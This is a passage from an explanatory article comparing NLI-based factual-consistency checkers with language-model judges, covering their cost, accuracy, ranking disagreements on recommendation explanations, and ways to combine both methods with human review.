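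Both judges in the comparison had to answer with a single token and couldn't reason first, which Balamurali and Cheng blame for the small Llama model's failure. GPT-4o also dates from 2024, so newer judges that reason before answering may well do better. The study was also unfair to word overlap, because it used a fixed threshold of 0.5, which long answers rarely reach against a short reference. Overlap's accuracy was only 29%, but a tuned threshold would have given at least 73%, the accuracy of accepting every answer.

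NLI's main advantage here is its lower cost. Balamurali and Cheng assume that GPT-4o uses around 200 billion parameters at a time, orders of magnitude more than the NLI model. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that strong judges agree well with people but add a cost for every query. The saving may be smaller with long documents, because an NLI scorer that pairs sentences may need hundreds of runs where a judge needs one.

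Accuracy on short answers also says little about how the methods rank systems that write longer texts. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, evaluated six systems that explain why a user might like a product. They split the explanations into single statements and measured precision, the average support for a system's statements in a reference based on the user's review. These are the results for mobile phones and accessories, in per cent:

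| System | Language-model judge | NLI |
|---|---|---|
| XRec | 32.3 | 10.4 |
| Att2Seq | 28.2 | 11.0 |
| CER | 26.0 | 18.8 |
| PETER | 22.4 | 16.2 |
| PEPLER | 21.5 | 22.4 |
| NRT | 11.1 | 24.8 |

The two rankings are almost reversed, with a Spearman correlation of −0.94. Kabongo and Guigue attribute the disagreement to granularity, since the NLI model compared one statement with another, while the judge was given the whole reference explanation. They also suggest that a system can get high NLI precision by making a few statements that are common in the data. NRT, which ranked first by NLI precision, covered only 3.7% of the reference statements by the NLI measure.

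In this study, the judge's results were more stable across systems and datasets, but they could still be consistently wrong. Without human ratings of the explanations, there is no way to tell which ranking is better. The judge was also Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose verdicts were unrelated to human judgements in the question-answering study, though the prompts and tasks differed. Labelling a few hundred statements from each system would have shown whether either ranking was right.

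An NLI scorer is better for checking very large numbers of short texts, or for scoring repeatedly during generation or training. A downloaded model also gives the same results next year, while a provider can change or withdraw a hosted judge. A strong language-model judge is better when evidence is scattered over a long document, when replies mix facts with small talk, or when someone needs the verdict explained. It is also harder to mislead with filler phrases, but Ramprasad and Wallace advise caution with myths, fiction and recently changed facts, where a judge may rely on its own knowledge instead of the source.

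A developer can also have the NLI model score everything and the judge check cases near the threshold. This won't catch errors that the NLI model scores highly, so the judge should also check a random sample of high-scoring cases.

The checker and the judge can agree and both be wrong, because they share some weaknesses. Both can mistake similar wording for support, and both can miss plausible additions. Some checkers were even trained on data from a model that could serve as the judge, as MiniCheck was with GPT-4. Human review should therefore include outputs that both methods accepted, since reviewing only the disagreements would miss the shared errors.
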